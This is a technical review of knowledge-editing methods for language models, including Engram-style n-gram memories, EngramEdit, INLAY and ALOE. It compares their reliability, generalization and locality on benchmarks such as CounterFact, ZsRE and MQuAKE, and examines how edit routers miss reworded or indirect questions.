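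The evidence does not establish that the tables hold the facts and the backbone does the reasoning. A reading test supplies the facts in its text, so it measures only one kind of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues concentrate on factual recall and reading because removing a component that the model trained with adds noise to tasks that mix several abilities. Their Engram model also beat a model of equal size without the memory by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but by only 3.0 on MMLU's exam questions. Factual recall might also collapse without the tables because the backbone no longer recognises names, even if it still holds much of what it learned about them. For editing, it is enough that the vectors strongly influence factual answers.

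### Which models have such a memory

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as models that use the design. Both developers' reports confirm this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists Engram as a component and links to the public weights. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a single n-gram layer and cites the Engram paper for it.

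The experiments with EngramEdit use a third model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, from *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026). Its simpler memory has no gate and averages the looked-up vectors with the ordinary token embedding before the first layer.

| Model | Parameters in the tables | Other parameters | How the vectors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 552 billion | Gate |
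| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 125 billion | Gate |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 37.1 billion | Average |

Cai and colleagues derive a version of their method for gated memories but report no experiments with it, so their results may not carry over to the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Between weight editing and an external memory

The developers train the tables together with the rest of the model, so overwriting a row is a form of weight editing. Overwriting a row could also affect any other n-gram that the hash assigns to it. Cai and colleagues describe their method as closer to weight editors than to systems that leave the parameters unchanged.

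EngramEdit's implementation, however, leaves the original tables fixed. It stores each change as a separate vector under the exact token sequence and adds that vector whenever the sequence appears. It is therefore an edit memory that selects edits by exact match on two to four tokens. Deleting the vectors should restore the old behaviour, and an experiment supports this. After 2,000 edits, the memory held 9,253 vectors. Switching off a fact's vectors, fewer than five on average, reversed the model's preference for the new answer on 5,228 of 5,850 prompts. The other 622 are about as many as one would expect without any edit, since the unedited model already preferred the new answer on roughly one prompt in ten. Switching off the same number of vectors from other edits did not reverse the preference on any prompt.

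Related systems use both built-in and external memories. Li's method overwrites rows of a trained Engram table with one user's facts while handling that user's request, then restores the original rows. *When to Adapt* (2026) attaches a new hashed memory to four layers of a frozen model, Qwen3-4B, to specialise it in a subject area, so the memory is clearly an external module.

### How EngramEdit computes an edit

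EngramEdit has to change the vectors for many wordings of a fact without much affecting other text that contains the same n-grams. It works in four steps:

1. The base model writes four rewordings of the edited prompt. The instructions ask it to vary the words just before the subject, because the system edits only n-grams that end at the subject's last token.
2. The system adds the same trial vector δ to the memory's output at that token in every wording. It adjusts δ by gradient descent until the model produces the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after a neutral prompt such as "The UK is a".
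3. It lists the two-, three- and four-token sequences that each wording activates.
4. It divides δ among the vectors for those sequences.

The last step solves one regularised least-squares problem for a whole batch of edits, which numbered 100 in the CounterFact and ZsRE tests:

minimise ‖AU − B‖² + Σ λ_j‖u_j‖²

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

Each row of A stands for a wording and each column for an n-gram, with a 1 where the wording activates the n-gram and a 0 elsewhere. The matching row of B is the δ required for that wording. Row j of U is u_j, the vector to add for n-gram j, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the penalties λ_j. Short and common n-grams get larger penalties because they occur in more unrelated text. With the published settings, λ_j ranges from 0.06 for a rare four-token sequence to 0.86 for the most common two-token ones.

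In a simplified example, the Burnham edit has two wordings, "The prime minister of the UK is" and "The politician who leads the UK is". The system edits only sequences of two and three tokens, and each vector is a single number with a target of 1.

| Wording | "the UK" | "of the UK" | "leads the UK" | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prime minister of the UK is | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The politician who leads the UK is | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

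With a penalty of 0.1 on every n-gram, the solution adds 0.65 to "the UK" and 0.32 to each of the longer sequences. Each wording then receives a total of 0.97, slightly short of 1 because the penalties pull every change towards zero.

If "the UK" instead has a penalty of 1 because the phrase is common, it gets only 0.15 and the longer sequences get 0.77 each. Both wordings still receive 0.92, but a question about companies that left the UK, which shares only "the UK" with the edit, now receives 0.15 instead of 0.65.

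But "What is the capital of the UK?" contains both "the UK" and "of the UK", so it receives the same 0.92 as the edited prompt. The answer may well not change, because later layers still process the word "capital", but the lookup itself doesn't distinguish the two questions. Adding four-token sequences such as "minister of the UK" would help, since part of the change could then be stored under a sequence that the capital question doesn't contain.

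### Results after 2,000 edits

Cai and colleagues compared EngramEdit with fine-tuning and weight editors, including UnKE's editor and MoEEdit, which is designed for models that split their feed-forward layers into experts. They also trained the same memory's vectors directly, using only the original prompts. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality as percentages. The paper calls reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity".

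| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.5 / 11.2 / 86.8 | 36.9 / 36.5 / 41.6 |
| UnKE | 84.5 / 58.0 / 47.5 | 86.9 / 79.0 / 49.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 / 67.1 / 63.5 | 85.1 / 78.7 / 44.4 |
| Direct training of the memory | 99.0 / 59.1 / 85.2 | 66.9 / 56.5 / 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 / 97.0 / 85.2 | 97.3 / 93.7 / 38.3 |

EngramEdit's main advantage on CounterFact is in generalization, and much of it comes from the extra wordings. With the same four rewordings, direct training's generalization rose from 59.1% to 90.7%, but MoEEdit's fell to 59.8%. The comparison includes no retrieval system and no routed memory such as MEMOIR or HoReN. As in the tests of IKE, the CounterFact scores compare probabilities rather than written answers.

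On ZsRE, locality here means the share of correct tokens in answers to unrelated questions, whether or not the edits changed them. EngramEdit scored 3.3 points below the unedited model, while UnKE and MoEEdit scored above it. Cai and colleagues correctly attribute the higher scores partly to newly corrected answers. But their analysis of a separate run also shows that EngramEdit turned 5.25% of predictions from right to wrong, compared with 2.95% for UnKE and 2.30% for MoEEdit. It kept about 87% of the predictions that had been right. EngramEdit therefore did more damage to correct answers on ZsRE than those two weight editors, although it did far less on CounterFact.

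Most of the damage on CounterFact comes from shared n-grams. Of the neighbouring prompts that the model answered correctly before editing, it got 3.2% wrong afterwards, and 92% of those contained an edited n-gram, usually from some other edit. Of the previously correct prompts that contained no edited n-gram, it got only 0.28% wrong, which may be due to rounding differences between runs.

### Reasoning steps can trigger the lookup

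On MQuAKE, whose questions depend on a chain of facts, EngramEdit did much better than fine-tuning when the model could reason step by step before answering, but little better when it had to answer at once.

| Method | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EngramEdit, direct answer | 9.5% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| EngramEdit, step by step | 36.9% | 20.1% | 15.1% |
| Fine-tuning, step by step | 12.6% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

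Weighted by the number of questions, these step-by-step scores average about 25% for EngramEdit and 8.5% for fine-tuning, the best of the other methods.

A likely reason is that the intermediate steps contain the names the lookup needs. One test case changes Fernando Santos's citizenship to the United Kingdom and the United Kingdom's head of state to Emmerson Mnangagwa, then asks for the head of state of Santos's country. The question never mentions the United Kingdom, but once the model writes that name in its reasoning, the n-grams for the head-of-state edit can become active. MeLLo's subquestions supply the relevant names in much the same way.

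Li found that the memory does not combine facts without written steps. A model that had learned who a user's doctor was could name the doctor, but could not say where the doctor worked unless the developer had stored that answer too. Even with written steps, EngramEdit failed on three quarters of MQuAKE's questions.

### Longer runs and shared names

Reliability and generalization stayed high on both datasets through 5,000 edits. On CounterFact, the average score on six general tasks stayed above 96% of its original value, with the largest drop in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each task had only 100 examples, so small changes in score are unreliable.

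By then the memory held vectors for 22,778 n-grams. If each vector has 3,072 entries, like the model's embeddings, that is about 14 million numbers per 1,000 edits, compared with roughly 8 million for HoReN.

Only 433 of the 5,000 facts shared an edited n-gram with another fact, but these accounted for 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompt. Facts in a real collection of edits might share n-grams far more often, because several facts about the same person or country often change. At the token "UK", the prompts "The UK's prime minister is" and "The UK's population is" activate the same n-grams. Cai and colleagues prove that such prompts must receive the same change in memories that add up their vectors, so no solution can match two different targets exactly.

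### When the wording contains no edited n-gram

A query that activates none of the n-grams edited for a fact doesn't receive that fact's update, even if its meaning is close to that of the edited fact. Other routed systems can also miss activations, but in EngramEdit, rewording the query is enough to cause a miss.

Cai and colleagues checked 4,000 rewordings not used for editing. Of these, 98.05% contained at least one n-gram edited for the right fact, and between 97% and 99% of those succeeded. The other 78 rewordings (1.95%) accounted for 50.36% of all failures. These figures imply that about 70 of the 78 failed, which is close to what the unedited model would do.

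The coverage is probably this high because CounterFact's rewordings keep the subject's name. For example, an edit to "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" is tested with "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language". A name of two or more tokens contains an editable n-gram of its own, so any prompt with the full name will usually activate it. But users often use other names. An edit stored under "the UK" might miss questions about "Britain" or "the United Kingdom" unless the generated rewordings included those names, and the model that generates them is instructed to keep the subject unchanged. The 98% is therefore weak evidence of coverage for aliases and indirect descriptions.

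Adding rewordings raised CounterFact generalization from 75.0% with none to 95.2% with two and 97.0% with four, but using six or eight barely changed it. Part of the gain comes from covering more n-grams. With more wordings, the least-squares solution also shifts more of the change to the n-grams they share. In the small example above, with a penalty of 1 on "the UK", five wordings would raise its share from 0.15 to 0.31, so a new wording that contains only "the UK" would receive more of the edit.

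The length of the n-grams has a similar effect to a router's threshold:

| Editable lengths | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 74.6% |

Editing longer sequences misses more rewordings but disturbs fewer unrelated answers. Editing single tokens lowers locality by more than ten points with no benefit.

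Li's experiments show the same dependence on wording. A fact written under one phrasing carried over to another only if both phrasings ended in the same tokens. When the fact was written under every anticipated phrasing, the model produced the right first token for 96.9% of rewordings, compared with 60–75% for retrieval systems. But that test covered only 16 facts with four rewordings each, and a developer can't anticipate every phrasing users will choose.

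### An edit layer on top of frozen tables

A second example keeps its edits further from the tables. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (November 2026), Kim trained a small transformer with 103 million parameters on top of fixed tables that a program had filled with word statistics from a large body of text. Writing new facts into these tables failed because the last few tokens before an answer are nearly always part of the question's template, so many different questions lead to the same entries. EngramEdit avoids this by editing at the subject's name instead of at the end of the prompt.

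Kim's solution is an external edit layer that stores each fact as a record with the subject's tokens, a hidden state as the key, and the answer. A record applies only if

- the subject appears word for word in the last 64 tokens, and
- the current hidden state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the key.

The layer then raises the score of the answer's next token to 1.5 above the highest score and repeats this until the answer is complete. The name identifies the subject, and the hidden state helps distinguish a question about who governs the UK from one about its capital. A new edit for the same subject and relation replaces the old record, so outdated answers don't accumulate as they can in HoReN.

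After 10,000 WikiBigEdit edits, the model answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their rewordings correctly, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were unchanged. Adding a fact took 12 milliseconds and no training. Kim compared the layer only with fine-tuning and LoRA, which recalled at most 36.3% of the edits.

The layer needs only a hidden state and the output scores, so it could probably work with an ordinary transformer too, though the published results come from one very small model. Its router depends on exact names, so a record for "the UK" isn't applied if the user writes "Britain". When a record does apply, the layer pushes the model towards the stored answer word for word, so the model might answer "Andy Burnham" to a true-or-false question about Keir Starmer that triggered the edit.

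## INLAY: how far unrelated answers are preserved, and whether tests can show it

A developer who corrects a model from outside wants every unrelated answer to stay as it was, and there is a simple argument that it will. When the router is silent, only the base model runs, so the output is the base model's own. Any damage to unrelated answers must therefore come from false activations. For a query outside the scope of every edit,

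P(answer changes) = P(router fires) × P(answer changes, given that it fires)

The share of unrelated answers that change can't exceed the rate of false activations, and it may be lower. SERAC's counterfactual model gets nearly every misrouted question wrong, but WISE's side memory may still give the old answer.

The argument covers everything the base model does, including abilities nobody has thought to test. However, it holds exactly only if the router leaves the computation unchanged when it does not activate.

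| System | What runs when the router is silent | Identical to the base model? |
|---|---|---|
| SERAC | The base model alone | Yes |
| GRACE, HoReN, WISE, MEMOIR | The original layer | Yes |
| MELO, ELDER, SoLA | The original weights, with the adapters off | Yes |
| EngramEdit | The original lookup, if the text contains no edited n-gram | Yes, apart from rounding |
| RRDA | The base model with the locality adapter on | No |
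| IKE without a router | The base model with an edit in every prompt | No |

ALOE, a system from September 2026, falls in between. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, give each edit an address vector v, which is compared with the hidden state h, and a vector u, which carries the new fact. The edited layer computes

output = Wh + Σᵢ gᵢ uᵢ

gᵢ = max(σ(αᵢ(vᵢ·h/‖h‖ − τᵢ)) − 0.001, 0) / 0.999

where τᵢ is a threshold, αᵢ sets how sharply the gate opens and σ is the same function as in Engram's gate. A gate is exactly zero if σ gives 0.001 or less. Above that, it opens gradually, so an unrelated query can receive a small part of an edit. After 839 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the final hidden states of unrelated prompts had shifted by 11.5% on average, but the median shift was zero. At least half of the prompts were therefore unaffected, and the others absorbed all of the change. The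 model's next token stayed the same for 96.5% of them.

### When most activations are false

Even a low rate of false activations can matter if few queries concern an edit. On easy questions, SERAC's router recognised 98.5% of those in scope and left 99.6% of the others alone, according to Mitchell and colleagues. As an illustration, suppose that users send 100,000 queries and that 100 of them concern edited facts. The router then makes

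- 100 × 0.985, or about 98, correct activations, and
- 99,900 × 0.004, or about 400, false ones.

Four out of five activations are false, although locality is at least 99.6%. The counterfactual model got only 12.3% of easy out-of-scope questions right, so about 350 of the 400 users would read a wrong answer, though the base model would have got some of those questions wrong too. The system would correct 98 answers and probably damage more than that.

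The result depends heavily on how many queries are in scope:

| In-scope queries per 100,000 | Correct activations | False activations | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 400 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 985 | 396 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 9,850 | 360 | 4% |
| 50,000 | 49,250 | 200 | 0.4% |

A benchmark that pairs each edited question with one unrelated question is like the last row. Even if it measures both error rates correctly, it can mislead readers about how often an activation is right in actual use.

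The real rate of false activations could be lower than 0.4%, because Mitchell and colleagues tested trivia questions, which probably resemble the edits more than a request to translate a letter does. It could also be higher, because they had only ten edits in memory. If every edit had the same independent chance of triggering by mistake, the rate would rise from 0.4% with ten edits to 33% with 1,000. That estimate is probably too high, since HoReN still had a locality of 0.99 after 1,000 edits.

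### How INLAY applies an edit

Singh (2026) argues in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that the usual tests can't measure whether a router correctly leaves a query alone. To check this, Singh built INLAY, a system that can try every action available to the router on the same query and score the results.

INLAY leaves the base model frozen and stores its edits in a table. Each row holds a key, which is an embedding of the question, and the tokens of the new answer. A separate sentence encoder computes the key, so the table still works if the developer replaces the base model. Adding a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds and requires no training, and deleting the row removes the edit completely.

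For each query, INLAY finds the closest key and applies three tests:

1. The similarity must exceed a threshold.
2. It must also exceed the similarity of the second-closest key by a set margin.
3. The query must concern the stored relation, such as "prime minister of", and not merely the stored subject, such as "the UK".

If the query passes, INLAY makes the model output the stored answer one token at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a score and, in the simplest setting, outputs the token with the highest score. INLAY adds a bias to the score of the next token in the stored answer. If "Keir" scores 14 and "Andy" scores 9, a bias of 6 raises "Andy" to 15, the highest score, and leaves all other scores unchanged. If the query fails, INLAY adds no bias, and the output is identical to the base model's.

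Like Kim's edit layer, INLAY can only recite the stored answer, even in reply to a true-or-false question.

In a run of 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, raising the margin test's threshold from 0 to 0.15 increased locality from 0.57 to 1.00. But the test may reject a correct match if the developer has stored the same fact in two wordings, because both keys will be close to the query. In the main CounterFact and ZsRE tests, Singh emptied the memory before each edit, so there was never a second-closest key and the margin test had no effect.

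### An audit of every choice

The audit used three question sets from *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark meant to bring editing closer to practice. Two are versions of CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF, and the third, WikiUpdate, is a set of real changes from Wikidata. *AKEW* supplies each edit as a single fact, as a paragraph containing it, and as a list of facts that ChatGPT extracted from the paragraph. The three sets and three forms make nine groups, with 1,689 queries in total.

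For each query, Singh ran three actions: reciting the stored answer, having the model reason over the retrieved text, and abstaining, which leaves the question to the base model. Singh then compared a perfect router, which picks a successful action whenever one exists, with a one-line rule for choosing among the actions. The rule recites the answer wherever the form of the edit allows it and otherwise has the model reason over the text.

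The two had identical scores in every group:

| Question set | Single fact | Paragraph | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 100.0% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| WikiUpdate | 99.6% | 42.8% | 48.0% |
| MQuAKE-CF | 100.0% | 81.0% | 85.7% |

Abstaining succeeded on only 19 of the 1,689 queries, and at least one other action also succeeded on each of those. No action succeeded on the 21% of queries that the one-line rule got wrong, so better routing could not have helped.

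Every question in the audit asks for the edited answer, so a system can't lose points by never abstaining. The audit is still useful because improvements on such a test can look like better routing. INLAY's own gates had lowered its MQuAKE-CF scores by up to 15.9 points. Singh then trained a component to judge whether a retrieved edit was reliable, and it raised the score by 15.9 points in two of the groups. The component had only stopped the gates from rejecting good edits, and the one-line rule did just as well, although the gain had looked like better judgment of each query.

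Singh also created the missing kind of question by withholding the relevant edit from memory for about half of the queries, so the right choice for those was to abstain. The perfect router then beat the one-line rule by 4.2 percentage points overall. Its lead was 7.9 points on the queries with withheld edits and 0.3 points on the rest.

Abstaining was the right choice for about 840 queries, but it was the only successful action on 52 of them. In the other cases, the base model may not have known the answer, or it may have answered correctly despite an irrelevant edit in its prompt. The 0.042 therefore confirms that abstention can be rewarded, but it is weak evidence of how much a good router would help in practice. Deleting an edit also leaves out the hardest cases, in which a closely related edit is still in memory.

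### How far the result reaches

Singh concludes that current benchmarks cannot measure this decision "at all", and extends the conclusion to every system descended from SERAC. That is too broad, because several benchmarks include questions whose answers an edit should not change. The audit does show a gap in AKEW, which tests whether edits succeed and whether multi-step questions get the new answer. Wu and colleagues list irrelevant facts as something they might add later.

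The original CounterFact is one test that can show whether unrelated answers are preserved. Its neighbouring prompts should keep their old answers, so a rule that always applies the edit does badly. GPT-J did badly in this way in the tests of IKE, when the new fact was placed before every prompt. Singh's appendix gives further evidence against the general claim. INLAY's locality was 1.00 on ZsRE but only 0.82 to 0.83 on CounterFact for the three larger models, so CounterFact did detect false activations. SERAC's test sets also contain inputs outside the scope of the edit, including the fact-checking claims that its router often misjudged.

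RippleEdits includes questions that the unedited model answers correctly by design, to test whether editing makes it forget. Pohl and colleagues found that, when GPT-J had to write its answers, the unedited model scored 0.543, higher than all four editors, which scored between 0.475 and 0.537. Abstaining on every question would therefore have scored best, the opposite of Singh's result. But when they instead checked each token of the expected answer, the unedited model came last.

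WikiBigEdit also tests near misses. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) pairs each update with a fact that has a similar subject and relation but a different answer.

*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest set of such questions. Each of its 311,000 entries, drawn from 25 fields, contains an edit, a question that the edit should affect and a question that it should not. The second question may share the edit's subject, relation or answer, or have nothing in common with it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

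| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7% | 51.8% | 100% |
| SERAC | 99.0% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| IKE | 93.5% | 89.5% | 80.8% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% | 100.0% |

In tests by Yao and colleagues, SERAC's locality was above 98% on ZsRE and CounterFact, so UniEdit reveals mistakes that don't appear with easier questions. GRACE's router again rarely activated, so it changed almost no unrelated answers, but it generalized no better than the unedited model.

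Adding reasoning steps to an unrelated question did not lower locality and sometimes raised it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a complex sentence has less in common with the edit. Answers were harder to preserve when a question shared both the edit's relation and its answer than when it shared only the answer.

Abstention can raise scores even on MQuAKE-CF if a system routes each reasoning step separately. INLAY's first step-by-step version scored 5.0%, compared with 22.5% for answering in one go. Most MQuAKE-CF chains combine one edited fact with one or two ordinary ones, but the program stopped without an answer at any step where it found no edit. Singh changed it so that the base model answers whenever retrieval finds nothing, and the score rose to 47.5%. The audit did not measure this benefit because it allowed only one choice for each whole question.

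The narrower conclusion still holds. If a test asks only about edited facts, it can't show that a router correctly leaves other queries alone, and a higher score may only mean that the router rejects fewer queries. The audit's samples are also small, with only 63 queries in each MQuAKE-CF group. One researcher did the audit, and all its tests use the same sentence encoder.

### Other questions about the same subject

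Locality is hardest to preserve when a question shares the edit's subject but asks something else, as HoReN's drop in locality on WikiBigEdit showed.

Singh tested this with RippleEdits on 100 edits. In the table, the first number is the score on questions whose answers should follow from the edit, and the second is the score on facts about the same subject that should stay the same.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
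|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.03 / 0.17 | 0.04 / 0.37 |
| Plain retrieval | 0.46 / 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.41 |
| WISE | 0.48 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.33 |
| INLAY | 0.31 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.17 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.09 |
| ROME | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.11 |

INLAY's score on the surviving facts was 70% below the unedited model's on GPT-J and 54% below it on Qwen. INLAY's output is identical to the base model's when the router does not activate, so the loss must come from false activations.

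Part of the cause seemed to be a bug. The program that generated the answers checked only the similarity threshold and skipped the other two tests. But when Singh fixed this and ran INLAY again, its overall score rose only from 0.225 to 0.228 on GPT-J and from 0.287 to 0.289 on Qwen. In a separate experiment, the relation test reduced the rate of false activations from 97% to 67%.

Plain retrieval had the best overall score on both models, at 0.396 and 0.438. It also scored higher than the unedited models on the surviving facts, so the retrieved text apparently helped with those questions too. These scores count correct answers rather than unchanged ones, so they don't measure locality in the usual sense.

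The scoring adds some uncertainty, because Singh counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected text anywhere. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, who tested the same kind of scoring, GPT-J completed "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" by writing about the Italian parliament. The answer still counted as correct because the model later mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome.

A router can learn to tell apart questions about the same subject if it trains on them. Zhang and Huang included such questions when they trained RRDA's word-comparing router, and Li, Xu and Xu did the same for ALOE. To test ALOE's addresses, they compared each of 632 queries with its own edit and 16 other edits about the same subject. The trained addresses ranked the right edit first 85.8% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the model's raw hidden states. At a threshold chosen on other data, 4.2% of the wrong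 matches still passed. That is about ten times the false-activation rate in the SERAC illustration. Users who ask about an edited subject are also likely to ask other questions about it.

The addresses also have to identify the subject. When the researchers removed it from the requests, the 632 edits shared only 179 different addresses.

In full tests on three benchmarks and three models, ALOE's locality was between 0.98 and 1.00, but only 22% to 47% of rewordings got the new answer. The gate opened to an average of 0.86 for edited questions and 0.06 for rewordings. The thresholds protect unrelated answers, but they often keep the gate from opening when it should. Without the step that sets the thresholds, locality fell by 96.5 points, while generalization rose slightly.

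### WISE against INLAY on CounterFact

INLAY had the highest combined score on CounterFact for GPT-J and Mistral-7B, but WISE scored higher on Qwen2.5-7B. The combined score is the harmonic mean of reliability, generalization and locality, so a low value on any one of them lowers it sharply.

| Base model | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | INLAY | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
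| GPT-J | WISE | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INLAY | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WISE | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

WISE does best on Qwen because it nearly matches INLAY on rewordings and changes no neighbouring answers. The comparison is imperfect because INLAY was scored on 5,000 examples and WISE on 2,000.

Some of Singh's other comparisons are doubtful. GRACE scored zero on the edited CounterFact prompts for three models, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues measured its reliability on ZsRE at 0.93 or higher. Singh attributes the failure to keys that rarely match rewordings, but that can't explain why GRACE failed on the edited prompts themselves.

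### Damage that locality tests miss

Weight editors tend to lose locality over long runs, but editing can also damage a model in ways that locality tests don't measure. Anand (2026), in *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad*, tested whether editing changes how a model uses retrieved documents about unedited facts.

Suppose the model remembers one answer and a passage in the prompt gives another. Anand measures the margin

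M = log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

If M is positive, the model favours the passage. Some passages agreed with the model's memory, while others contained a genuine update, a false claim, or a false claim with an appeal to authority. A model that uses evidence well should follow the updates and resist the false claims, and it should be most confident when it is right.

Anand applied 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 facts about other subjects. The error score in the table averages the model's errors over its most confident decisions, then over progressively larger shares of all its decisions. A rise means the model's confidence has become a poorer guide to which decisions are right.

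| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Cautiously tuned LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |

The LoRA edits did not change accuracy on MMLU's exam questions, but they made the model much worse at judging evidence. They also tripled its perplexity, so they had damaged it in other ways. Random noise strong enough to raise perplexity to 26 raised the error score by 0.088, nearly as much as LoRA did. MEMIT is the more convincing case because it raised perplexity only slightly.

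The problem also appeared in a full retrieval system. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 45% after MEMIT's edits and 47% after LoRA's. Real searches are unlikely to return such a difficult mixture every time, so the loss in ordinary use is probably smaller.

Anand also found that three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to roughly chance accuracy on MMLU after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit on Qwen, for example, scored 0.275 on questions with four choices. Edit success was still 1.00, and the locality scores were not unusual. Locality tests can therefore miss even a collapse of the model's general abilities.

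The size of the effect is uncertain. On Mistral-7B, the rise in the error score after LoRA edits ranged from 0.047 to 0.149 when the same 1,000 edits arrived in different orders. But even the smallest rise was more than ten times the largest rise from matching noise.

Anand did not test routed memories. If the router selects no memory, the base model uses evidence exactly as it did before the edits. But retrieved documents become part of the prompt, and a router that takes the whole prompt as input may respond to them. For example, a question about flood defences might trigger the Burnham edit because a retrieved article mentions the prime minister.

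## Questions that get past the router

A missed activation occurs when the router fails to activate a stored edit that applies to a question. Neither the user nor the developer gets a warning. The user sees the wrong answer, "Keir Starmer", written as fluently as a correct one. In the router's log, the error looks the same as correctly activating no edit for a question about the weather.

Singh measured how often WISE's stored edits fail to reach the output. Of 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, 141 passed the editing toolkit's own test, but only 98 produced the right answer when GPT-J wrote freely. Singh attributes the loss to WISE's router, but some of it may come from the toolkit's test. Such tests often supply the earlier words of the right answer while the model predicts the next one. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit, which has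 no router, scored 96% with this help and 78% without it.

### Where the match is lost

Rewording, which tests the router's embedding, is the best-studied cause of missed activations. GRACE misses most reworded questions, while HoReN catches most of them. But Fang and colleagues explain that the rewordings in ZsRE come from translating each question into another language and back. These rewordings tend to be mild, so HoReN's generalization would probably be lower than 0.93 on questions phrased by real users.

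Indirect references are harder because the subject's name is missing. To match "Who replaced Keir Starmer?" with the Burnham edit, the embedding has to reflect that Starmer was prime minister. The embedding network has its own training cut-off, and one trained before July 2024 could not have learned this. Pronouns are even harder, since "Who leads it?" has almost no content to embed. Routers that match exact names, such as those in EngramEdit and Kim's edit layer, can handle these questions only if the subject's name appears elsewhere in the prompt.

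A long conversation before the question can mislead a router, depending on which token positions the router uses. HoReN usually averages the hidden states of the last 60% of the prompt's tokens. If a 1,000-token prompt is a conversation about gardening that ends with a 12-token question on another subject, the question makes up only 2% of the 600 tokens averaged, and the resulting vector mostly represents gardening. A router that uses only the last token avoids this dilution, but that token's hidden state still depends on the earlier conversation. EngramEdit is less affected because it runs its lookup at every position, but this also means that any earlier mention of an edited name can activate the edit.

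Some questions need the edited fact only as an intermediate step. "How old was the UK prime minister when Tony Blair took office?" is mostly about an age and a date, so the Burnham edit may be the closest one in memory and still score below the threshold. Routing can also happen too early. GRACE and HoReN choose a memory entry based on the prompt, before the model writes anything, and don't choose again if its reasoning later reaches "the prime minister is Keir Starmer". MeLLo avoids this by searching memory again for every subquestion.

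Matching a question to an edit in another language requires a multilingual embedding. Even then, a German question and an English edit may get a lower score than two English sentences with the same meaning, so a threshold calibrated on English pairs could be too strict. EngramEdit's exact match fails because "Vereinigtes Königreich" and "the UK" have different tokens.

A user who asks for code or a story may need an edited fact without asking about it. They might request a short story in which the British prime minister visits a school, or a program that prints the names of the G7 leaders. The embedding of such a request mainly reflects the task, so the router may miss the edit. The program may also need several edits at once, whereas most routers select only one. Standard benchmarks consist largely of questions and sentences to complete, so their scores provide little evidence of how often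 routers fail on these requests.

Edits containing long passages can fail in a related way when a user asks about one detail. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models recalled such details less well when the prompt lacked the text that had preceded them in the edit. Recall was worse for details near the end of a passage, but it recovered when the preceding text was restored. The training objective caused this problem by teaching the model to predict each word from all the words before it. An override module trained in the same way could have this weakness even if the router picks the right edit.

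### Asking five times

SERAC's router recognised 85.5% of hard in-scope questions in the tests by Mitchell and colleagues. Suppose a user asks for the same fact in five different hard wordings, and each has an independent 85.5% chance of activating the edit. The chance that all five do is

0.855⁵ ≈ 0.46

so at least one gets past the router 54% of the time. With ten wordings the figure is 79%. For easy questions, where the router's accuracy was 98.5%, five wordings get past it at least once only 7% of the time.

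Real attempts aren't independent, because they concern the same edit and usually the same subject. The 85.5% is an average, and some edits are harder to recognise than others. In the extreme case, the router would recognise every wording for 85.5% of edits and no wording for the rest. Five attempts would then get past the router for 14.5% of edits, the same share as one attempt.

The truth is probably in between. In an invented example, the router misses 5% of wordings for four fifths of the edits and 52.5% for the remaining fifth. The average miss rate is still 14.5%, but the chance of at least one miss in five is now

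0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁵) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.475⁵) ≈ 0.38

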